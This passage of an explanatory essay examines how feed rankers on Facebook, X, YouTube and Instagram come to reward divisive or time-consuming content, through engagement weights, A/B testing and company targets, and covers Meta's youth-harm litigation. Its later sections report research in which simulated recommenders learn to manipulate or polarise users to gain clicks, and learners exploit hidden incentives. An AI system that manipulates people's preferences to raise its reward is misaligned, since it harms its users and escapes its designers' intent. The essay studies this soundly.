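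Lars Backstrom, Facebook's vice president of engineering, said in the company's defence that any algorithm risks promoting something objectionable, and that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. He added that Facebook employed a team to find and limit such problems. But this defence treats the outrage as a misuse of the formula, when publishers who wrote posts to draw comments were doing what it rewarded. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is a good answer to the charge that the change divided whole societies, but not to the narrower charge that it rewarded divisive posts.

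### Replies and ragebait on X

Facebook's case is known from leaked documents, but on X outside researchers recorded the feeds. In their study of users' values, Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 participants through a browser extension. The sample matched quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship.

In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers explain that they built a tool to label posts by the values expressed in them, so that they could compare the posts with the participants' values. Several of the same researchers used a language model for this kind of labelling in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. Such labels can be wrong, for example if a tool misreads a post that quotes a cruel remark to condemn it.

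The values in the amplified posts correlated negatively with the users' own. The reported correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, where −1 would mean complete opposition and 0 no relation, so the tendency was modest among Democrats and almost absent among Republicans. 404 Media's summary, that X's algorithm learns what you hate and shows you more of it, somewhat overstates the result for the average Democrat in the sample and greatly overstates it for the average Republican.

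The researchers traced the clash to replies, partly by ruling out other explanations. Most of the accounts people followed shared their values, and people engaged with plenty of posts they agreed with. But their replies were often to posts that clashed with their values, and the posts X amplified tended to resemble those.

Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but a large weight could make them count for more than all other interactions combined. Suppose the other interactions were all likes, the model's predictions matched these frequencies, and X was still using the weights Twitter published in 2023. For every hundred interactions, replies would contribute about 92 points and likes about 47, so two-thirds of the total would come from replies. With the August 2026 weights, replies would supply about 42%. X has not said which weights it was using in autumn 2024.

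Another possible explanation is that X's feed favoured the same values for every user. It was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about looking after people or protecting nature. Applied to everyone, this would clash more with the values of users who care most about nature and the welfare of others, even if the feed had learned nothing from their replies. Epstein told 404 Media that there may be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. In the article republished by Stuff, the researchers favour the explanation that Democrats object more than Republicans to the posts they reply to.

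This observational study cannot show that the weight on replies caused the clash, because the researchers did not change the weight for some users and leave it alone for others. Posts that draw replies may rise for other reasons, such as their subject, and the researchers collected the feeds in the last weeks before a presidential election. The study also cannot show that users would have preferred not to see the posts. Someone who values tolerance may want to see intolerant posts to answer them.

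Bier, X's former head of product, reported that ragebait fell roughly tenfold after X raised the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts in July 2026. This is better evidence for the role of replies because, if he is right, X ran something like the experiment that the researchers could not.

Bier's figure is hard to assess because he didn't say how X had defined or counted ragebait. When he announced the change in July, he called it a "small tweak". According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he said the algorithm had been missing data about users who follow each other, which had made reply sections feel like a "battleground". Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* (2026) pointed out at the time that X had not said how it would measure success.

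The change also leaves strangers with a reason to provoke. A stranger's insult now competes with better-rewarded posts from friends, but each predicted reply still raises its score. Insults from friends are rewarded more than before.

By December 2026, X had raised the weight of a like in its formula from 0.5 to 0.708, while a reply between people who follow each other still counted for 20, according to Mick. The code also includes a rule that would apply a 70% cut to strangers' posts that draw more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this rule "negativity" and has it switched off.

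## How company targets and product tests shape what a feed pursues

X's published code gives a reply a weight of 5 but doesn't include the reason X chose that number. Large platforms mostly set the weights in a ranker by testing versions on their users and keeping the ones that do best on some measure. That measure is a second objective, in addition to the one the formula uses to select posts. The staff who run the tests know what it is, but a user could read all of the ranking code without finding it, because it need not appear there.

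### How an A/B test works

Suppose an engineer wants to raise the reply weight from 5 to 7. The company can test the change with an A/B test. Software randomly assigns two million users to stay on the current version, A, and another two million to get the new one, B. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics and habits. If a clear difference then appears between them, the new weight probably caused it.

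Before the test starts, the team chooses a main metric, such as the average minutes a user spends on the app each day. It also sets limits, which engineers call guardrails, on how much the new version may worsen other metrics. One guardrail might be that the share of surveyed users who say they are satisfied must not fall by more than half a percentage point.

After a week or two, the team compares the groups. They will always differ a little by luck. If daily minutes vary between users with a standard deviation of 40, then the standard deviation of the difference between the group averages is

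40 × √(1/2,000,000 + 1/2,000,000) = 0.04 minutes,

or about two and a half seconds. A gain of six seconds a day is therefore probably real, although no user would notice it. Large platforms can steer by effects that nobody could find by looking at a feed.

If B beats A on the main metric and stays within the guardrails, the company will usually give B to everyone, and the next idea has to beat B. Managers can overrule the test results, but they often follow them. In 2020, when Zuckerberg considered the wider fix for reshared posts, he used Facebook's points system as a guardrail, so the fix had to pass a check based on engagement.

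### How launches add up

A company that keeps choosing versions of a feed by time spent can push the feed towards increasing it, even if the scoring formula has no term for it. In the invented example below, the formula counts only predicted likes and replies. The main metric is minutes per day, and the guardrail is the half-point limit on satisfaction.

| Reply weight | Minutes per day | Satisfied users | Decision |
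|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 7 | 40.0 → 40.5 | 70.0% → 69.6% | Launch |
| 7 → 9 | 40.5 → 40.9 | 69.6% → 69.2% | Launch |
| 9 → 11 | 40.9 → 41.2 | 69.2% → 68.8% | Launch |
| 11 → 13 | 41.2 → 41.4 | 68.8% → 68.4% | Launch |
| 13 → 15 | 41.4 → 41.5 | 68.4% → 68.0% | Launch |
| 15 → 17 | 41.5 → 41.4 | 68.0% → 67.6% | Reject |

The team set the reply weight to 15 because, of the values it tried, 15 kept people on the app longest. Anyone who read the code would see only a formula about likes and replies. Keeping people on the app is an implicit objective of the ranker, though the team stated it explicitly at the top of every test report.

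The guardrail also failed, even though every launch stayed within its limit. Each launch lowered satisfaction by 0.4 points, and the five together lowered it by 2 points. If the engineer had proposed going from 5 to 15 in one step, the company would have rejected it. A company can catch this kind of drift by leaving a small group of users on the old version for a year and comparing them with everyone else, as long as it then acts on the result.

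The changes don't have to involve weights, and nobody has to understand why they work. Suppose a company tries fifty unrelated ideas in a year, half of which lengthen visits by 0.2% while the other half shorten them by the same amount. Launching all fifty would leave time spent about unchanged, but launching only the 25 that lengthen visits would raise it by about 5%. When a program does the choosing instead of a committee, the same kind of selection can bring out incentives that a learning algorithm's designers had tried to keep out.

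A/B testing doesn't itself favour time spent over other metrics. If the team in the table had used satisfaction as its main metric, it would have rejected the first change and tried lowering the reply weight. But time spent can be measured on every visit, whereas few users answer surveys, and a service that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer.

Short tests also miss some harmful effects. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user whose feed becomes too "moreish" eventually stops opening the app, but a two-week test may record only her longer sessions. A test that divides readers into two groups also doesn't show how writers will respond. Both groups see posts by the same writers, who have little reason to adapt their posts to a version that most of their readers don't have. If the company launches a version that rewards quarrels, the writers adapt afterwards, as the Polish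 and Spanish parties told Facebook they had.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube has changed its measure of success more openly than most companies. Before 2012 its recommendations were built largely around clicks, so a video with a misleading title or picture could do well even if viewers left within seconds. That year YouTube began to favour watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at the company, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change despite the fall because it had decided that its old metric was wrong.

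YouTube then made watch time a company target. In John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book about goal-setting, Goodrow describes the aim of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. YouTube reached it that autumn. The objective was explicit within the company, but a viewer would have had no way to see it.

YouTube did not base every decision on its watch-time target. Goodrow recounts that it stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos with shocking pictures, and that three weeks later watch time among the affected users was down by half a percent. The company stood by the decision, and within three months watch time had recovered and grown. Goodrow is praising his own team's judgment, but his account shows how a short test can mislead about the long-term effect even on the metric it measures.

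Since then YouTube has added surveys that ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". Most viewers never get a survey, so a model predicts what they would have answered. YouTube now tells creators that it aims for viewers' long-term satisfaction when it recommends videos. A predicted rating is still a proxy, but it is probably closer to what viewers want than a click was, because viewers can say in a survey that they regret the hour they spent watching. YouTube has not published how much weight it gives the ratings relative to plain watch time when it ranks videos or decides what to launch.

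### Goals and milestones at Instagram

Lawsuits in the United States have made some of Meta's internal targets public. In a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, alleged that Instagram and YouTube had deliberately made their services addictive and had hooked her as a child. On 18 February, her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Zuckerberg about a statement to Congress that Instagram did not give employees goals for increasing the time people spend on it. Fortune (2026) reported that Lanier produced internal documents that seemed to contradict this statement.

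In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set out goals, listing more time spent first, according to a Wired report quoted in *Zuck in the dock*. Other documents described goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13. Zuckerberg replied that he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

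In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, which Fortune (2026) described in March, he acknowledged that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. If he was telling Congress only about current practice, the 2015 email doesn't contradict him.

Two other documents are harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's account. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle reported for CNN, in *Takeaways*, that a 2022 list of "milestones" for Instagram projected that the average user's time would grow from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. In another document, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that Reels, its short-video feature, had driven time spent to new highs, and that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to overtake TikTok on that measure. Instagram introduced Reels widely in 2020, so Mosseri must have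 written this well after the company, by Zuckerberg's account, had moved on to other metrics.

Zuckerberg told the jury that a milestone is not a goal, and that the figures only showed what Meta could expect if its work was good, according to Duffy and colleagues. He said Instagram now concentrates on "utility and value", and that time spent served as a proxy for how well it was doing against competitors. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* instead called the 40-minute figure a "daily engagement target" that Instagram had set and planned to raise.

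Both readings are reasonable from the documents alone. A restaurant that improves its cooking may expect more customers next year and write down a forecast without planning its menu around it. But managers can easily come to treat a number with a date attached as a target they have to reach. If Instagram missed its milestone, someone would presumably ask why, and a version of the feed that added a few seconds would look more attractive at the next launch meeting. The milestones grow by just under 5% a year, which is about what the company with fifty ideas achieved by keeping the ones that lengthened visits.

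The way a company uses its figure for time spent shapes the feed, whatever the company calls that figure. Suppose a test finds that a new version of Instagram makes people more satisfied and shortens their visits by 1%. If Meta launches it, time spent is a forecast or at most one consideration among several, but if Meta regularly rejects such versions, time spent is an objective of the selection process, even if Meta's documents don't list it as a goal. Records of launch decisions could show which is the case far better than a planning document can.

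The limited public evidence about such decisions is mixed. Facebook launched its 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" although Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site. This supports his claim that time had stopped being the main target, but the points system that replaced time as the target also measured engagement. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in a later trial that the company had focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. Béjar knows the company from the inside, but he has campaigned against its safety record for years, and his general description doesn't show which metric decided any particular launch.

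Even proof that a feed has a target for time spent would not by itself show that it favours provocative content. Such a feed would favour whatever keeps people on it, which for some may be videos about birds.

### What the verdict and the settlement changed

In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded Kaley $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied them a new trial and wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley regardless of the content she saw there (CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*).

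The verdict leaves open whether milestones are goals, because a company can be negligent, or fail to take reasonable care, about an effect it never aimed at. The court also repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The finding therefore concerns features that keep people on the app and isn't evidence that the ranker promotes divisive posts. In a second Los Angeles trial, two teenagers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed with no last page) for their compulsive habits. Meta settled with both before the jury heard the case, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

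In a much larger case, a coalition of 51 attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about it. Meta denied the allegations, but in August, after about a week of trial in Oakland, it settled for up to roughly $17 billion over ten years. About $5 billion of that is due only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

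Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day that several early reports described it as awaiting court approval. She worried about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them, but said she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak", Daily Journal reported. She entered the consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, on 26 August, and it took effect the next day.

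Most of the judgment's terms limit when and for how long teenagers can use the apps. By default, they get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can loosen either rule. Of the terms in PPC Land's (2026) clause-by-clause account, the one on a "Non-Personalized Feed" bears most directly on ranking. By late December 2026, Meta must let teenagers choose, as their default, a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow or have befriended. It must offer the choice within ten days of identifying a new teen account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns off the reminders, and it may not preselect or favour either option. Parents who supervise an account can impose the chronological feed.

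Predicted engagement no longer decides the order of the main feed for teenagers who switch, but the ranker can work as before for everyone else. The terms that PPC Land describes don't limit the weights in the scoring formula or forbid Meta from using time spent to choose between versions of the feed. Meta may not use data about children under 13 for "algorithmic optimisation", but it has to remove those children from its services anyway.

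The privacy group EPIC makes this criticism most fully in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). It argues that "the underlying system that produces these harms remains substantially intact", because Meta can still use behavioural data to work out how to keep people on the app, and because the chronological feed is optional rather than the default. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law likewise told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too much on parents and doesn't remove default algorithms designed to stop children leaving. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the deal doesn't address infinite scroll, which the European Commission has been pursuing as an addictive feature.

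Defaults matter a good deal. The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) reported from the trial that very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminders while they had to switch them on themselves. More should use the new choice of feed, since Meta has to ask each teenager repeatedly which one they want. It is unclear how many will give up a feed that a model has fitted to their habits.

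The time limit restricts total use but does not change what the feed shows. Béjar compared it to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. The limit is also far above the 46 minutes in Instagram's milestones. That figure is an average for all users, and some teenagers will certainly hit the limit, but Meta could considerably increase the time a typical user spends each day before reaching it.

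Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, and this exemption could also interact badly with product tests. If Meta kept judging versions of its feed by total time, a version that steered teenagers towards long videos would tend to win, even if no employee intended it. The judgment bars Meta from suggesting long videos once a teenager has reached the limit, but the steering could happen earlier in the day.

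Elsewhere the judgment does set numerical targets for Meta. Within a year, for instance, any age check that Meta licenses from another company must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. Béjar praised this part of the deal for its measurements, goals and independent testing, but complained that the agreement otherwise lets Meta define harm. Meta must also show teenagers pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform. One team at Meta could therefore be testing ways to make teenagers stop while another tests feeds that make them stay, and only the first team would have to report to the auditor.

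The auditor can see internal documents and raw data only as needed to check that Meta is carrying out the agreed terms. Its recommendations don't bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If the auditor comes across the metrics Meta uses to choose its feeds, the attorneys general may learn them, but the public probably won't.

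New Mexico asked a court to order Meta to change its algorithms, which the state said created harmful feedback loops. Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused in August, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*. He instead ordered a time limit for teenagers of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

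## How a learning recommender could come to change its users

Engineers use product tests to choose between versions of a feed that they have already built. A system that learns by trial and error can find strategies that no engineer thought of, and one of these might be to change what its users want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media feeds already do this.

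Russell considers a system that maximises the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. Such a system can learn what she likes and show it to her, but he argues that it can do better by making her more predictable, because it can then pick items she is almost certain to click. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable in this way, so the system will tend to push users towards extremes. He describes the user's mind as the part of the world that such a system learns to change to earn more reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

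Russell has since repeated the claim with varying caution. In his shorter essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he suggests only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. In a later statement for US senators, he counted manipulation by recommenders among the risks from existing AI systems.

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the recommender shows her. It helps a system that counts clicks only if it makes her more likely to click on something the system can supply. Making her more predictable is not enough, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable.

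Russell is right about today's feeds only if changing users brings a system more reward than serving them as they are, its learning process can discover how to change them, and some feed in use has learned to do it. Most research since his book has studied the incentive or used simulations to test whether an algorithm can learn to change users.

### When a preference shift pays

Suppose a feed shows a woman one post today and one tomorrow. She clicks on 30% of posts about birds and 20% of quarrels. Seeing a quarrel today would make her like them more and raise her chance of clicking on one tomorrow to 60%. Seeing a post about birds today wouldn't change her chance of clicking on either kind tomorrow.

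| Today, then tomorrow | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, birds | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Birds, quarrel | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Quarrel, birds | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Quarrel, quarrel | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A ranker that predicts her next action compares 0.30 with 0.20 and shows her birds on both days. Now suppose that engineers use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward summed over time. If the reward is the total number of clicks, the best strategy is to show a quarrel today, because the system loses 0.10 clicks now and gains 0.30 tomorrow. Engineers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ. The quarrel still pays if

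0.20 + 0.60γ > 0.30 + 0.30γ,

or whenever γ is more than one third.

The engineers in this example wrote "maximise clicks over two days" and nothing about the user's tastes. Changing those tastes is an implicit objective of the system, and the engineers may not know about it.

The next-action ranker can also change her tastes. If her chance of clicking on a quarrel today were 31% instead of 20%, the ranker would show her one, and her tastes would shift just as much. But that shift would not affect its choice. If her tastes were fixed, the ranker would still show her the quarrel today, whereas the reinforcement learning system would go back to showing her posts about birds.

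The argument in Russell's book depends on the algorithms having a long-term objective. But the objective he describes there, the probability of a click on the items presented, does not reward a system for giving up a click now to get more clicks later. His essay does make the needed assumption, saying that the algorithms manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective". X's published ranker does not fit that assumption, since it scores each post by what the user will do with that post.

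One post will rarely change anyone as much as in the table. Suppose each quarrel raises her chance of clicking on the next one by a single percentage point. A system that shows her only quarrels then does worse on each of the first ten posts than one that shows her birds, and falls 0.55 clicks behind. It catches up at the twenty-first post and is ahead from the twenty-second. To discover this strategy, a learning algorithm has to try a long run of choices that look like mistakes, or work out from shorter runs that those choices would eventually lead to more clicks.

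Large platforms can already detect very small effects in their A/B tests, so random variation is less of an obstacle than it may seem. It is harder to tell whether they have algorithms that would combine such effects into a plan.

### Incentives hidden from the learner

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that rewarding a system only for its next action does not always avoid the incentive that long-run rewards can create.

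Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. If developers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, its score can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its audience becomes easier to predict. The audience can change in this way when people's interests shift, or when the people whose clicks were hard to predict leave. Such shifts can also be good. A collision alarm that works well helps prevent the crashes it predicts, which makes those predictions false.

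Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and it is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. They call an incentive "hidden" if it is present but not revealed, meaning that it is hidden from the learning algorithm, whether or not engineers or users know about it.

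The researchers built two simple tests to see which algorithms act on the incentive. In one, a system predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A system fails if it guesses above 0.5 to make the next prediction easier.

In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses the agent one point in the next. An agent therefore averages minus half a point a round if it always defects and zero if it always cooperates. The researchers rewarded the agent only for the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to get more later, which is the behavior they wanted to rule out.

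Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their training settings. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each still learned only from the current round, but a learner that tended to cooperate had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it had a higher score when the program selected which learners to copy. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed wins an A/B test runs a similar selection process on top of the feed's own learning.

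Learners could also fail without selection between them. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action leads to, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even with a discount factor of zero. Its previous move was usually the same as its current one, so it attributed rewards from its earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

As a remedy, the researchers tried "context swapping", which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the simple tests this reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels, although some small populations still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

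Krueger and colleagues simulated a simple news feed in which users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and used the service more often the more that topic interested them. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but the users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the audience often narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

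The researchers had built drift into the environment, so their finding is that switching from ordinary to population-based training increased it. The increase occurred only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Among less accurate ones, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, perhaps because they could not learn to respond to the incentive.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

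*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) studies a system with an openly long-term reward. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, to find the routes by which a recommendation can earn a reward. In the intended route, the system recommends an article, the user clicks, and the click earns a reward. In another, the article can change the user's opinions, which then affect what she clicks on later.

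The system never observes users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A diagram without opinions could not explain this difference, so it must include a path through them.

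They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting a user's opinions. The system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it has learned to recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. By this definition, the reinforcement learning system in the two-day example exploits tampering and the next-action ranker does not, even when both show her a quarrel.

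Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulation to test whether a recommender would exploit users' tendency to become more polarised when they see opposing views. The recommender trained on five users and made 30 recommendations to each, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on field studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they simplified it heavily.

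The recommender, trained by Q-learning, ran 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of each run showing left-wing and centrist articles to identify their leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's tastes did not respond to recommendations in this way, and the recommender showed articles that matched them.

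The sacrifice can increase total clicks, as a rough calculation shows. Showing the strong left user right-wing articles for a quarter of the session, or about seven and a half recommendations, loses about 2.25 expected clicks. To recover them over the last 15 recommendations, the system has to raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to 55%, which is well below the limit.

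But a much cruder rule earned about as much. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept recommending the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm kept arriving at the polarising strategy, even when repeatedly retrained, though a strategy that did not exploit tampering would have earned similar rewards. The result also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling out the polarising strategy. However, the comparison doesn't show how much polarisation added to the rewards, because about a third of the crude rule's random choices also came from the opposing side and would have polarised users a little.

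Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy given enough training. The large systems they worry about use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and has no such guarantee. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that polarising users can be a winning strategy in a world with these rules, but weaker evidence that an industrial system would find that strategy among millions of posts.

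An owner could also deliberately train a recommender to manipulate its users. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards that encouraged them to polarise or depolarise users. Changing users is then the explicit objective, hidden only from the users themselves. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that anyone is doing this.

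### Estimating shifts before release

To avoid such effects, a company needs to know what a recommender will do to people before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al. (2022) proposed learning this from records of what users saw and chose under earlier recommenders.

The method trains a neural network on these records to estimate a user's preferences at each step, and checks the estimates by how well they predict her next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, it simulates a session. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts which one the user will pick and how her preferences will change, and the process repeats.

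The forecast does not show whether a change is bad, since people's tastes change all the time and often for the better. Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and treat large departures from these as a warning, without trying to define good changes. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would happen if a feed picked items at random, which is their rough stand-in for having no recommender.

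Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle. Users' preferences started near 130 degrees. When their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, users behaved less randomly and a recommender could get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this setup so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

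The table gives total scores per user for three of the paper's recommenders. The first score column measures engagement with the chosen items under the user's preferences at the time. The other two columns score the same items under the user's initial preferences and under the preferences she would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
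|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained with reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the one that looked only one step ahead. But the items it led users to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. It also moved most users' preferences to the same part of the preference circle. The one-step recommender moved them in the same direction, though less strongly, so removing the long-run reward reduced the shift but did not eliminate it.

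The penalised version added the two safe-shift measures to the reward, with the same weight as engagement. It did far better on both measures, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a 30% drop, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. A company that rejects new versions of its feed for shortening visits by 1% would not accept it. A company replacing a next-step recommender would lose about 8% of its engagement.

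These results come from training directly on the simulated users. The penalty worked almost as well when the system trained only on the neural network's imitation of those users, with a combined score of 15.52 compared with 16.05. A company would have to train on such an imitation to avoid experimenting on people.

The method has two weaknesses when applied to a real feed. It relies on an assumed rule for how people choose items given their preferences, and its estimates are worse if that rule is wrong. The safe shifts may also rule out changes that people welcome. If a feed introduces someone to astronomy and she takes it up as a hobby, her preferences have moved away from both what they were at the start and what they would probably have become with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method is too cautious in this way.

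### Influence without a bad objective

A recommender may change what people see in unwanted ways even when it has no incentive to change them and its objective is exactly to benefit them. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a standard model in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one item from a set and learns how good each item is. The algorithm finds out how much an item benefited the user only if she reacts to it, and some items draw reactions more often than others. For example, a provocative post might get a reaction half the time and an educational one only a tenth of the time, even if both are equally good for her.

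The effect on the feed depends on what the algorithm does when a user doesn't react. If it keeps showing a chosen item until the user reacts, it will show the educational post ten times on average for every reaction and the provocative one only twice, so the educational post gets more exposure. If it instead shows each chosen item a fixed number of times before choosing again, the two get roughly equal exposure. Dai and colleagues also construct an algorithm that shows an item more times the more often it draws reactions, which favours the provocative post.

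All three meet the usual standard for soundness, because their average shortfall compared with always showing the best item shrinks towards zero over time. An engineer who checked only that measure could choose any of them without noticing how they differ.

Equal exposure may not produce equal results either. If the feed shows each of the two posts 100 times, the provocative one gets about 50 reactions and the educational one about 10. Writers who see those numbers have a reason to be provocative, even though the algorithm didn't favour provocative posts.

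The work of Dai and colleagues is theoretical and does not measure the size of these effects on any platform. In their model, a user's reaction reveals how much the user benefited, which makes the problem easier than it is in a feed like X's. The result matters mostly for attempts at reform, because a platform could replace engagement with a perfect measure of user benefit and still show some kinds of content too much for reasons unrelated to that benefit.

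### Reinforcement learning in deployed feeds

Several large platforms are known to have used reinforcement learning. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues described a YouTube recommender they had trained with REINFORCE, a long-established reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among the leaders in this work and report that it brought significant gains in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans also cite research from Facebook, where one use was deciding which notifications to send, a different task from ranking a feed.

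More recent systems use the method differently. OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is a generative recommender. It produces the identifiers of videos piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces words, instead of scoring a list of candidates as X's ranker does. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it was handling about a quarter of Kuaishou's requests in 2025 and increased the time people spent in the app.

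OneRec first learns to predict which videos users will watch, and then improves by reinforcement learning. The model generates 512 video recommendations for each of a random 1% of the users in its training data. A second network gives every video a "preference score", learned from users' clicks, likes, viewing and other actions. Training then makes the model more likely to recommend videos with above-average scores and less likely to recommend the rest.

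This reward covers one video at a time, so it leaves out the later rewards that could make a preference shift worthwhile. In the two-day example, this kind of training would favour birds. Someone who knew only that Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning might easily assume the opposite.

Another part of OneRec's training has a slightly longer horizon. Kuaishou discards the half of its recorded sessions with the least playing time and trains the model to imitate the rest. This could favour a video that leads people to watch more of what follows, though only within the same session. If Kuaishou also picks new versions of the model by how long people stay in the app, this could bring back some of the long-run incentive, as selecting among learners did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

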